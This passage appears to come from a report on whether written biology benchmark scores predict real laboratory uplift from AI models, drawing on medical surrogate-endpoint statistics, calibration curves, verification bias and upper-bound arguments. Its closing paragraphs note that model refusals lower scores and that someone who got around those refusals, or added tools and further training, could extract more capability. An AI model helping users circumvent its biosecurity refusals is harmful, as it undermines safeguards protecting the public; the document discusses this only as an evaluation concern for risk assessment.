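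One remedy is to focus on the questions that still distinguish between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. An average over all the questions would understate those gains.

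Testing only a few models also makes the estimated correlation very imprecise. If a study of five models found a correlation of 0.71, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.47 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be negative or nearly perfect. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 with five models, or about 0.63 with ten.

Each model's bench result is uncertain. If 77 people used each model, as in Active Site's AI group, the standard error of each success rate in the gradual-rise example would be about three percentage points, while neighbouring models differ by only one. Researchers would need roughly 635 people per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% success rate from 9%. At Active Site's cost per participant, comparing two models this way would cost about $16 million. But about a dozen people per model would be enough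 to distinguish 5% from 60%, so small trials could detect an alarming jump even though they cannot measure a gradual rise.

### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades with surrogate endpoints, which are easily measured results, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that they use in place of outcomes such as survival. Trials with surrogates are faster and cheaper, but a plausible surrogate can be badly misleading.

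The best-known failure involves heart drugs. Research in the 1980s had linked extra heartbeats after a heart attack to an unusually high risk of sudden death, according to an account from the US National Institutes of Health. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in people whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, NEJM Journal Watch reports, 63 of the 755 people taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing these beats in people with few or no symptoms does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

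Patients with more extra beats were more likely to die, so the original correlation was real. But extra beats can be a sign of a damaged heart without causing the patient's death, and a drug can do harm that a count of heartbeats does not measure.

Written scores could fail in the same way. Developers might train a model to write more complete protocols, which would raise its scores without helping a novice who cannot follow them. The opposite failure would be more dangerous. If a new model is better at interpreting blurred photographs or badly worded questions, its users may do much better at the bench while its score on a test written by experts barely changes.

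*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors applied CAST too widely, extending its results from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence. Readers of a disappointing bench trial could make the same mistake, because the results of students using mid-2025 models are weak evidence about trained biologists using the models of late 2026.

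#### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the four criteria that researchers usually derive from it. In a bench trial, the "treatment" would be the model a user receives, the surrogate could be the score for a protocol the user writes with its help, and the outcome would be whether the experiment works.

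| Criterion | In the heart example | In a bench trial |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment affects the outcome | The drug changes survival | Changing the model changes the success rate |
| Treatment affects the surrogate | The drug changes the number of extra beats | Changing the model changes users' marks |
| The outcome depends on the surrogate | Patients with fewer extra beats live longer | Users with higher marks succeed more often |
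| The surrogate accounts for the whole effect | Among patients with equally many extra beats, the drug makes no difference to survival | Among users with equal marks, the model makes no difference to success |

The last criterion is the most demanding. If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, it requires that P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). This means that once you know the surrogate, knowing the treatment does not improve your prediction of the outcome. Extra beats failed this criterion as a surrogate for death, because the heart drugs reduced them and still increased deaths.

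Suppose some users of an old model and some users of a new one write protocols that score seven out of ten. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second succeed at the bench, the scores don't measure everything that affects success. The new model might, for example, be better at diagnosing faults during an experiment. A model's own test score is harder to check because it is the same for everyone who uses that model. Researchers would have to find two models with equal scores and compare their users' bench results.

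Few surrogates could pass this strict test, and it is difficult to prove that one has. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that a single trial usually lacks the statistical power to do so. A small trial may find no remaining effect of the treatment only because it is too small to detect one. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about finding good surrogates, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. It would be unreasonable to reject written scores merely because they don't capture everything a model does for its users.

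#### Association across patients and across trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues developed a more practical approach, which combines many trials to estimate how good a surrogate is. *Surrogate endpoint for overall survival in assessment of adjuvant therapies*, a study of liver cancer treatments, uses their distinction between two levels of association. A surrogate is associated with the outcome at the patient level if people with better surrogate results also have better outcomes, and at the trial level if treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome.

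The trial-level analysis can be as simple as fitting a straight line:

β = a + bα + error

In each trial, α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate and β is its effect on the outcome. Trial-level R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in β across trials that α explains. The heart example shows why patient-level association is not enough, and British guidance for assessing new treatments, quoted by Weir and Taylor (2022) in *Informed decision‐making*, warns against relying on that association alone.

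For AI, each trial would compare two models on the same bench task. α would be the difference between the models' written scores, and β the difference between their users' success rates. A high trial-level R² would mean that differences in written scores predict differences in success rates at the bench, which is close to what a developer wants to know about a new model. But each trial provides only one data point for fitting the line, so even a large trial of two models cannot establish the relationship.

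There is no natural R² threshold for a valid surrogate. Weir and Taylor report that some agencies have proposed cut-offs, but think context matters too. The liver cancer study calls correlations above 0.9 "excellent" and those between 0.5 and 0.75 "good". By those labels, the correlation would be excellent for the harmless gradual rise but only good for the alarming jump.

#### The surrogate threshold effect

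The surrogate threshold effect, the smallest change in the surrogate that predicts a real change in the outcome, is a more useful measure for a trigger. It accounts for the slope of the regression line and the uncertainty of predictions from it.

Suppose earlier trials had shown that every ten extra written marks add three percentage points to bench success, and that 95% of new results fall within nine percentage points of the prediction. An increase of 30 marks would then predict a gain of nine points, with a range from 0 to 18. The surrogate threshold effect is therefore 30 marks, because the whole range is above zero for any larger increase. If 95% of results fell within three points of the prediction, the threshold would be ten marks.

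Drug regulators use the bottom of the range to avoid approving a useless drug, but a developer worried about misuse might care more about the top. If the developer considers a gain of 12 percentage points dangerous, the top of the wider range reaches that level after an increase of ten marks (3 + 9), and the bottom after an increase of 70 (21 − 9). From the same data, the developer could justify a trigger at ten marks if it wants to act when a dangerous gain is possible, or at 70 if it wants to act when one is almost certain.

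### The search for correlates of uplift

SecureBio has proposed looking for "correlates of uplift", results on written tests that would predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. The idea is modeled on the "correlates of protection" used in vaccine research, such as easily measured immune responses, which researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people.

Researchers would first record in detail how participants in a bench trial used AI, and where it helped or misled them. They would then look for written questions that test the same abilities, and write new ones where none exist. If one model's advice caused a common mistake and another's prevented it, the models' answers on the written test should show the same difference. Finally, they would check whether the gap in uplift between two models, or two generations of models, matches the gap in their scores.

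These steps combine two approaches that Weir and Taylor distinguish in medicine. One, common in vaccine research, traces a causal path from the treatment to the surrogate and from the surrogate to the outcome. Examining participants' mistakes fits this approach. The other, common in cancer research, compares the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome across trials, which is similar to comparing gaps between models. A developer should want both, because a causal explanation makes it more likely that a relationship will hold for the next model, and a comparison across models shows whether the explanation accounts for much of the uplift.

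Written tests could save a lot of money because they are much cheaper than bench trials. According to SecureBio, running its written test on a new model costs only a fraction of what the test cost to develop. Developers could also use the test before releasing a model. A few good bench trials might therefore support frequent, cheap monitoring of many models.

The study of the cloning task by Rodriguez and colleagues is a promising first step. They isolated one decision, the choice of DNA pieces, on which researchers can test newer models without a laboratory. Scores on a set of such problems could plausibly correlate with uplift, though researchers would still have to show that better answers lead to more success at the bench.

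A reader commenting on SecureBio's proposal noted that the inference requires many assumptions. Researchers have to judge whether bad advice caused a participant's failure, whether a newer model would have given better advice, and whether the participant would then have succeeded. Replaying old questions to a new model doesn't fully resolve these uncertainties, because a different first answer would have led the participant to ask different follow-up questions.

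Searching through many tests also makes chance correlations more likely. If researchers compare 20 independent tests across five models, and none of the tests has any relationship to bench success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a correlation above 0.88. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the test first and then checking whether it predicts the results of a trial that wasn't used to choose it.

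Written tests may also become too easy for new models before anyone has validated them. SecureBio expects that researchers can run bench trials perhaps once a year, while a written test usually stays useful for only a few generations of models. It suggests linking old and new tests by running both on the same models. This would keep the written scores comparable, but scores on the new test's harder questions might correlate differently with bench success, so researchers would still need some new bench trials.

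### A correlation that would support a trigger

The most useful evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns each participant to a single model or to the internet alone. For example, researchers could assign 60 people to each of five models and 60 to the internet alone, which would total about $4.5 million at Active Site's cost per participant. The bench task should be one that a fair number of people can complete, such as cell culture.

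The choice of models matters as much as their number. Some should have similar release dates but different scores, so that release date cannot explain the result. Ideally, one model would have strong general abilities but little training in biology. The scores should come from one test, run the same way on every model and hard enough to separate the best ones. They should also extend to the level at which the developer plans to act, since the sudden-jump example shows how wrong a prediction beyond the tested range can be.

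The researchers would then fit a line or curve relating written scores to uplift over the internet-only group, and publish its slope and the range of likely results for a new model. Before the next trial, they would use it to predict the uplift from a model whose results were not used in the fit. If several such predictions were accurate, a developer could reasonably set a trigger at the score where the predicted range reaches a level of uplift it considers dangerous, at least for similar users and tasks.

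A trigger could need less evidence once a bench trial has found dangerous uplift from one model. Another reader of SecureBio's proposal argued that a more capable successor presumably also provides dangerous uplift. The developer would then need to know only that a model with a higher score is unlikely to help users less, not how much uplift each extra mark adds. This assumption is much weaker than a straight-line relationship, and it holds for both columns in the five-model example.

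## Calibrating a score to the chance of success at the bench

To judge how much danger a model adds, a developer needs to know how likely an experiment is to work if somebody follows the model's advice. A calibrated score gives that chance directly. A ten-point score s is calibrated if P(success | s) = s/10 at every point on the scale, so a 7 means a 70% chance.

A score that fails this test can still be useful. If protocols that score 7 consistently work 20% of the time, the developer can read a 7 as a 20% chance of success. This requires a calibration curve, which gives the observed success rate at each score.

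### Building the curve

Researchers would grade a set of protocols on paper, carry out every one of them in a laboratory, and compare the two. Here are invented results for 200 protocols:

| Score | Tried | Worked | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 40 | 0 | 0% (0% to 9%) |
| 3–4 | 40 | 4 | 10% (3% to 24%) |
| 5–6 | 40 | 10 | 25% (13% to 41%) |
| 7–8 | 40 | 20 | 50% (34% to 66%) |
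| 9–10 | 40 | 30 | 75% (59% to 87%) |

These scores are too optimistic at the top. Protocols that score 9 or 10 should almost always work, but a quarter of them fail.

Researchers can also fit a smooth curve, usually by logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bs

Here p is the chance of success and s is the score. The constant b measures how steeply the odds of success rise with the score, and a sets the overall level. For the invented results, a is about −4.3 and b about 0.57. A protocol that scores 4 then has about a 12% chance of working, and one that scores 8 has about a 56% chance.

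A correlation between the bands' scores and their success rates is less useful for a decision than the curve, because the correlation would stay the same if a badly equipped laboratory halved every rate in the table. A developer can also multiply a probability from the curve by the number of people likely to make an attempt, or by the harm that would follow.

Developers usually report a model's average score, which can hide differences in how often models' protocols work. Suppose half of an erratic model's protocols score 10 and half score 0, while a steady model's protocols all score 5. Both average 5. But if protocols scoring 0, 5 and 10 work 0%, 20% and 80% of the time, the erratic model's protocols work 40% of the time and the steady model's only 20%. A developer should therefore convert each protocol's score into a probability of success before averaging.

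A real example comes from data analysis rather than bench work. In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to draw biological conclusions from raw data on single cells. AI judges scored each of 1,068 runs for partial progress, and a separate check determined whether the final answer matched one the researchers had verified. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with correct answers (0.29), but among the highest-scoring tenth of runs, 47 of 106 were correct (44%), compared with about 8% of the rest.

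In the same data, 78 of the 125 correct runs scored outside the top tenth, so a rule that acted only on the top tenth would miss most of the successes. Readers also cannot treat the scores directly as probabilities of success, because the failed runs still averaged 58.7%.

### The UK institute's feasibility rubric

The UK AI Security Institute designed its ten-point scale to work as a probability. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain in *Long-Form Tasks* that a 10 stands for a protocol that is almost certain to work if someone carries it out as written. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks an essential component and would fail unless somebody corrected it. To earn a score, a protocol must meet the requirements for that score and for every lower one. An AI grader checks the requirements in order from the lowest score and stops at the first one the protocol fails to meet. It grades each protocol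 ten times, and the institute takes the median.

Because of this rule, an excellent protocol with one early omission gets the same low score as a hopeless one. In an example from Pencharz and colleagues, two protocols both score 2 because they lack the same component, but with it added, one would score 3 and the other 8. Pencharz and colleagues therefore also award partial credit for everything a protocol gets right. For a user who can spot a gap, or ask the model to fill it, partial credit might predict success better than the main score.

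The probabilities on the scale came from expert judgment. A small group of specialists decided which requirements belong to which score and at which score feasibility begins. Pencharz and colleagues would prefer the consensus of a larger group. The scale is therefore a forecast that laboratory results could confirm or correct.

The UK AI Security Institute has done some of that laboratory work. In its December 2025 report, it says that models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024 and that it then verified "select protocols" in a real laboratory to validate the scores. The report does not give the number of protocols tested, their scores, or the number of failed attempts, and it does not identify the experiments, the laboratory, or the people who did the work.

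The institute withholds its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is a good reason not to name the experiments. But a table of scores, attempts and successes would not help anyone repeat them, and it would let outsiders check the scale. Without that table, the public evidence shows only that some AI-written protocols can work in the lab.

The lack of data also matters for the institute's finding that AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely" and added that the institute had tested the capability in a real laboratory. The first claim confuses odds with probability. The second is too strong because the institute describes laboratory checks of selected AI-generated protocols, not of those the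 non-experts wrote.

Estimating the benefit at the bench from this result requires knowing how often protocols on each side of the cut-off work. Suppose again that 20% of the internet group write a feasible protocol, which means about 54% of the AI group do. If feasible protocols work 40% of the time and infeasible ones never do, AI raises the share of people whose experiment works from 8% to 22%, or 2.7 times. But if infeasible protocols work 10% of the time, perhaps because people notice what is missing and add it, the share rises from 16% to 26%, or only 1.6 times. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how often low-scoring protocols work, and the institute has published no data on this.

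### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this kind of gap verification bias. If doctors take a biopsy only from patients with a positive scan, they learn how often a positive scan is right but not how many cancers the scan misses. Similarly, a laboratory that tries only high-scoring protocols learns how often those work but not how many low-scoring ones would have worked too.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 protocols, of which 300 score 5 or more and 700 score less. Researchers try 20 of the high-scoring protocols, and 15 work. They would estimate that 75% of the high-scoring protocols work, or 225 in total (with only 20 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 91%). The share of working protocols that the cut-off catches still depends on the 700 that nobody tried:

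| Success rate of low-scoring protocols | Working protocols among the 700 | Share of all working protocols that score 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 97% |
| 5% | 35 | 87% |
| 20% | 140 | 62% |

The laboratory results are the same in all three cases, but the protocols that work despite low scores are the ones that could lead to a missed danger.

The UK institute's checks by human experts have the same limitation. For each task, the institute randomly picks five protocols that the AI grader rated feasible and asks two experts to grade them. In a task about genetically engineering petunias, the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the few protocols they saw. This is good evidence that the AI grader was too lenient on that task. But the experts saw no protocols that the grader had failed, so they could not tell whether it was also too harsh.

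Rubric scores may be too harsh because a rubric has to list every valid way of doing an experiment. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the grader will wrongly give a low score to a sound approach missing from the list. If a model found an unusual but workable method, its protocol would therefore score low, and nobody would send it to an expert or a laboratory.

Researchers who build AI systems for science also tend to test only the top scorer in the laboratory. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtoPilot and compares it with several other systems on 294 tasks. ProtoPilot averaged 94.7 out of 100, and the runner-up averaged 91.5. Only ProtoPilot went on to the laboratory, where it did well. In one experiment, sequencing confirmed 15 of the 16 intended DNA variants. The runner-up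 might have done just as well or much worse, so the study cannot show whether a three-point lead improves the chance of success at the bench, or by how much.

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores for seven systems with the preferences of three laboratory scientists and found a rank correlation of 0.929. However, the scientists were also judging the protocols on paper. The agreement shows that the automated score can replace their judgments, but not that either can predict what happens at the bench.

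To avoid verification bias without trying every protocol, researchers can try a random sample of the low-scoring ones and give those results more weight. If they tried 100 of the 700 low-scoring protocols and three worked, they would estimate that 21 of the 700 work.

### How many low-scoring protocols to try

Showing that a success rate is very low takes many failed attempts. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of working, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, researchers need 299 attempts without a success, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05.

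| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If no attempt succeeds, the number of attempts needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. A single success raises the number needed for the 1% limit from 299 to about 473.

High scores take far fewer attempts to check than low ones. Five successes in five attempts show with 95% confidence that a success rate is above 50%. This may be one reason laboratories concentrate on promising protocols.

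Even if low-scoring protocols are nearly useless, 299 attempts might not be enough to show it. If their true success rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 failures in a row is only 22%. To have a good chance of showing that the protocols are nearly useless, a developer would have to plan a larger study that allows for a few successes.

At Active Site's cost of about $12,400 per participant, 300 novices making one attempt each would cost about $3.7 million. Technicians or robots could probably do the work for less, but their success rate might be quite different from novices'.

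The calculation also assumes independent attempts. Ten attempts at each of 30 protocols provide much less information than one attempt at each of 300, because a protocol that omits a crucial ingredient will probably fail every time. If attempts at the same protocol have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts at 30 protocols are equivalent to only about 55 independent ones, and 300 failures would show only that the success rate is below about 5%. Sivakumar and colleagues allow for a similar problem in their written test by keeping questions from the same source protocol together when they calculate confidence intervals.

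Three hundred failures with protocols that score 0 would be poor evidence about protocols that score 4, which may need only one correction. A developer that wants to treat low scores as reassuring should therefore make most of its attempts with protocols that score just below the cut-off.

### Laboratory checks by SecureBio and OpenAI

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small laboratory check of one of SecureBio's tests. In the test, an AI agent writes code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids to join pieces of DNA. A computer checks the code against a list of requirements, partly by simulation. For the laboratory check, researchers ran code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, and DNA sequencing confirmed that all three runs succeeded.

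Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the researchers ran the check in June 2025 and chose o4-mini-high because it scored high on the test and could interpret images. They did not try a low-scoring model. The main results cover eight other models and give no score for o4-mini-high, so readers cannot plot even one point on a calibration curve.

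The check is more informative about why a written score can be too low. The model succeeded more often in the laboratory than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because it did not always check its work during the written test, though it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, a human assistant passed on the robot's error messages, which real users would also get, and the model usually fixed each mistake on the first try.

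OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 suggested changes to a routine, harmless DNA cloning procedure, scientists tried them, and the model used the results to suggest more. The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA.

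OpenAI published no written scores for the suggestions, so this is not a calibration study either. But it had less verification bias than the other laboratory work described here. The scientists tried 44 versions of one step and 13 of another without first filtering out those that looked weak, although they postponed some that required materials they did not have. If experts who had not seen the results graded those 57 suggestions on paper, OpenAI could draw a rough curve relating grades to improvement without any new laboratory work.

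The project also shows the danger of reporting only the best results. The scientists measured each suggestion once in the initial screening. When they retested the top eight versions of the DNA-joining step, many of the improvements shrank. Some had probably ranked high partly by luck. For the same reason, the success rate of a few hand-picked protocols will tend to be too high.

Evaluators can also avoid the cost of new experiments by writing test questions about ones that scientists have already done. OpenAI did this with Labwork Bench, in which models must link changes in real laboratory protocols to the results. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for the life sciences, scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The answers come from laboratory experiments, so no grader has to guess whether a change would work. However, predicting a result is a different skill from writing instructions that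 somebody else can follow.

### Errors by AI graders

Experts need a lot of time to grade long protocols, so most testers use AI graders, whose mistakes affect the calibration curve. Suppose complete protocols work 60% of the time and incomplete ones 5%. With a perfect grader, a passing score would mean a 60% chance of success. If half of the protocols that an AI grader passes are incomplete, the chance falls to about 33%.

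Consistent leniency is not a serious problem if researchers use the same grader to build the curve and to score new models, because the curve already accounts for it. But the curve is no longer valid if they switch to a better grader or revise the rubric. This could easily happen with the petunia task, where many of the disagreements arose because the rubric required protocols to name a specific component and the AI grader accepted a generic one. Pencharz and colleagues suggest either dropping such a requirement or spelling it out more strictly. Either revision would change the scores of the same protocols.

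Random scoring errors flatten the curve that relates score to success rate. Some bad protocols get high scores by mistake, which lowers the success rate among high scorers, and some good ones get low scores, which raises it among low scorers. As a result, high scores look less alarming than they should, and low scores look less reassuring.

Testers can reduce random errors by grading repeatedly or by simplifying the scale. Sivakumar and colleagues chose three levels of credit because an AI grader applies a coarse scale more consistently. Neither method removes errors that all graders share, so agreement among AI graders is weak evidence of their accuracy. In the study by Diks and colleagues, the average correlation between pairs of AI judges was 0.90, but the correlation between their scores and correctness was only 0.29. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) reports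 a similar pattern in 792 runs, with a correlation of 0.93 between judges but only a modest one with correctness.

Errors that vary between models are harder to handle. Diks and colleagues found that their judges' scores partly reflected the style of a model's work. If a grader favours thorough, confident writing, a new model could score higher than an old one without being any more useful at the bench. A curve based on the old model would then overestimate the danger from the new one.

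### Other users, laboratories and models

A calibration curve depends on who carried out the protocols as well as on the protocols. In SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of Active Site's cloning task, 41% of novices with a workable design succeeded, and experienced molecular biologists would probably do much better with the same designs. In the logistic formula, less skill mainly lowers a. If a fell by 2 in the invented example, the chance of success for a protocol that scores 8 would drop from 56% to about 15%.

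Skill might also change the shape of the curve, because an expert can notice a missing step and add it. Some low-scoring protocols would therefore work for an expert but never for a novice. Most experiments also involve trial and error, which a score for a written plan does not measure. For this reason, Pencharz and colleagues consider it unclear whether their tasks can stand in for studies of people working in a laboratory.

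Results also vary between laboratories. In the Red Queen Bio project, a robot and human scientists each tested one of GPT-5's improved procedures against the standard one. The new procedure did better by a similar factor in both settings, 2.13 for the robot and 2.39 for the humans, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. If an experiment needs a minimum number of colonies to count as a success, a curve based on the human results would greatly overestimate the robot's chance of success.

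Jiang and colleagues used software to check whether AI-written code would run on a laboratory robot. One system, LabScript-AI, had average code-quality scores between 80.5 and 87.3 on four types of robot, but its code passed the checks 56% of the time on one type and only 9% of the time on another.

Models with nearly the same score can also have very different success rates. On the full set of 294 tasks, Grok-4.3 scored 83.4 for code quality and GLM-5.1 scored 84.4, but 35% of Grok-4.3's programs passed the checks, compared with 6% of GLM-5.1's. Someone who had fitted a curve to Grok-4.3's results would have expected GLM-5.1 to pass about six times as often as it did. A new model could equally turn out to be much more helpful than its score implied.

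A developer can find such errors with a small trial of each new model. Suppose the existing curve predicts that half of 30 randomly chosen protocols will work. If the curve still holds, between 10 and 20 should work about 95% of the time. If 25 work, the developer would know that the curve underestimates the new model, and could raise its estimates while collecting more data. Thirty attempts are too few to detect a small change, or to show whether low-scoring protocols now work occasionally rather than almost never. Detecting that second change would again take hundreds of attempts with low-scoring protocols.

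## Low scores as reassurance and high scores as an upper bound

Without a calibration curve, a developer cannot convert a high score into a probability of success in the lab. A low score may still be useful, because a model that can't write or repair a protocol on paper seems unlikely to guide anyone through the real experiment. METR notes that, until recently, companies could cite models' below-expert scores on biology tests to help rule out danger.

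### The argument for ruling danger out

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To give dangerous help, a model must be able to give competent written advice.
2. The test measures how good the model's advice is at its best.
3. The model scores low.
4. Therefore, the model cannot give dangerous help.

Safety researchers call this an inability argument because it relies on what the model cannot do rather than on safeguards. In this argument, a high written score is necessary but not sufficient for the danger to exist.

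If the model scores high, the developer loses its reason for reassurance, but the score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The written part of a driving test has the same limit. It can identify people who aren't ready to drive alone, but people can pass it without ever having driven.

Luca Righetti described this "weird one-directionality" in a 2024 essay for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. He imagined the head of an AI company whose model ranks in the top 1% at the Biology Olympiad. Critics object that the contest tests facts anyone could look up, so scientists write questions that a web search can't answer, and the model does as well as PhD students. The company then tests whether the model can troubleshoot protocols. Models of the time did much worse at this than PhD-level researchers, so the imagined company is relieved and releases its model. If next year's model passes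 the protocol test, the company still won't know whether the model is dangerous and will need an even harder test.

A low score on an easy written test can be much stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that 98% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones would score high on the test. By Bayes' rule, a high score raises the probability of danger only to about 13%, while a low score reduces it to 0.7%.

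### The weakest necessary step

The mathematics behind the argument is simple. If an experiment requires steps A₁ to Aₙ, then

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ≤ min[P(A₁), P(A₂), …, P(Aₙ)]

The chance of completing every step is no higher than the chance of completing the hardest one, because everyone who finishes has completed that step.

The inequality holds whether or not the steps are independent. Multiplying the chances together gives the right answer only if they are, as the three core tasks in the Active Site trial show:

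| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest success rate for one core task (the upper bound) | 16% | 12% |
| The three success rates multiplied together | 2% | 1% |
| People who completed all three | 5% | 7% |

Multiplying the tasks' success rates gives too low a figure, probably because people who did well at one task tended to do well at the others. Hong and colleagues also let people attempt virus production only after they had grown cells successfully, so those two results are not independent.

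The bound also applies to steps within a task. In SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of the cloning task, 29 of the 77 people in the AI group had a workable design for their last attempt, so at most 38% could have succeeded, however skilled they were at the bench. Twelve people (16%) succeeded. With only 77 people, the true share with a workable design could be as high as 49%, so a cautious developer would use that figure as the bound for a similar group.

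If a newer model gave everyone a workable design, the bound would rise to 100% and no longer help to predict the success rate, which might rise a lot or hardly at all. A written score of 90% is also uninformative if it is only an upper bound, because anywhere from none to 90% of users might succeed.

The success rate on an easy bench task can also serve as an upper bound for a harder one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the harmless virus in its trial as generally simpler to build than influenza. If everyone who could build a harder virus could also build the simpler one, the AI group's 18% success rate is an upper bound for the harder task. This bound applies only to similar people with the same models and the same amount of time.

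One blocked step is not enough to rule out danger if another route leads to the same result. A cook without yeast can still make bread rise with baking soda. With several routes, the chance that at least one works is at most the sum of the upper bounds for each route. If the weakest step in each of four routes has a 3% chance of success, the chance that any of them works is at most 12%. A tester therefore has to find a weak point in every route, or in a skill that all of them require.

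### People who would succeed anyway

In the internet group, 14 of 76 people completed the cloning task without any AI. A model that scored zero would not have kept them from succeeding. A low score can therefore limit estimates of a model's uplift, but not estimates of how many people would succeed.

Suppose a model helps only by giving competent advice. Everyone who succeeds with it then either would have succeeded anyway or received such advice, so

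p ≤ q + c

The success rate is p with the model and q with the internet alone, and c is the share of users who get competent advice from the model. The uplift in percentage points, p − q, cannot exceed c. If 18% would succeed with the internet alone and the model gives competent advice to 5%, at most 23% will succeed with the model.

But a low score can leave room for a large relative increase. If only 0.1% of people would succeed without the model and c is 2%, up to 2.1% could succeed with it, which is 21 times as many. A developer could then rule out a gain of five percentage points, but could rule out a tripling of the success rate only if c were 0.2% or less.

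A small measured uplift can also result from giving the comparison group too much help. For one virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave the novices the published paper the task was based on, while the AI models had to find relevant literature themselves. They think this probably reduced the uplift they could observe. A small difference on that task would be weak evidence about how much AI would help someone who otherwise has to find the right paper alone.

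### Users who need only part of the answer

The premise that dangerous help requires competent advice is easiest to accept for a beginner who needs help with everything. An expert may need help with only one step. Suppose an experiment has three independent steps, and a model raises the chance of completing the last one from 5% to 50% but is useless for the other two:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Overall success |
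|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner without the model | 20% | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Beginner with the model | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| Expert without the model | 95% | 95% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Expert with the model | 95% | 95% | 50% | 45% |

If the model solves half the problems about the last step and none of the others, its average score on a test that covers all three steps equally is about 17%. That low average is misleadingly reassuring, because the expert's success rate rises by about 41 percentage points. For an expert, the useful bound comes from the model's score on the skill the expert lacks. METR says the Active Site trial directly addressed only the threat from novices, and that trials with teams of experts will be substantially harder to run.

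According to *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a written test of complete plans for assembling DNA, leading models can simulate many of the individual operations but do not reliably combine them into a workable plan. A failing answer typically looks complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knows what the experiment requires will see the mistakes. An experienced molecular biologist routinely checks for many of them. A low score on this test is therefore decent evidence that a beginner who follows the model's plan will fail, but poor evidence that an expert will, since an expert may correct the plan in a few minutes.

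Writing a protocol may not be a necessary step. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can spot errors planted in a public protocol, but Epoch AI points out that a person with bad intentions can look up the correct version, so it is unclear what the test measures. A model that writes poor protocols might still explain a published method well, or diagnose a failure from a photograph. It might also do much better in conversation. In the laboratory check of SecureBio's robot test, the model usually fixed its mistakes once a person passed on the error messages. To rule out dangerous help, a developer would need low scores for each of these kinds of assistance, unless they all depend on one skill that the model lacks.

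### Scores that understate ability

Tests often don't measure a model at its best. SecureBio says scores are typically lower bounds on ability, because a motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of a model than a standard test does. The user might add web search or other software, train the model further on biological data, or give it more background information. Righetti notes that in the troubleshooting test that reassured his imaginary company, the human experts could use tools and the models could not.

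An example from computer security shows how much a better setup might raise scores. Righetti cites work by Google's Project Zero in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2% on one kind of software vulnerability test and GPT-4 Turbo, using a set of tools called Naptime, scored 71%. Since both the model and the tools changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tools. Still, a developer that had relied on the first result would soon have been badly wrong about what AI could do.

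Refusals can also make a score understate what a model can do. SecureBio found that two models that refused many questions, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, outscored a newer model on the questions they answered. If a model refuses 80% of questions and answers half the rest correctly, it scores 10% when refusals count as wrong. Someone who got around the refusals might get correct answers to far more than 10% of the questions, though perhaps fewer than half, because the refused questions may be harder.

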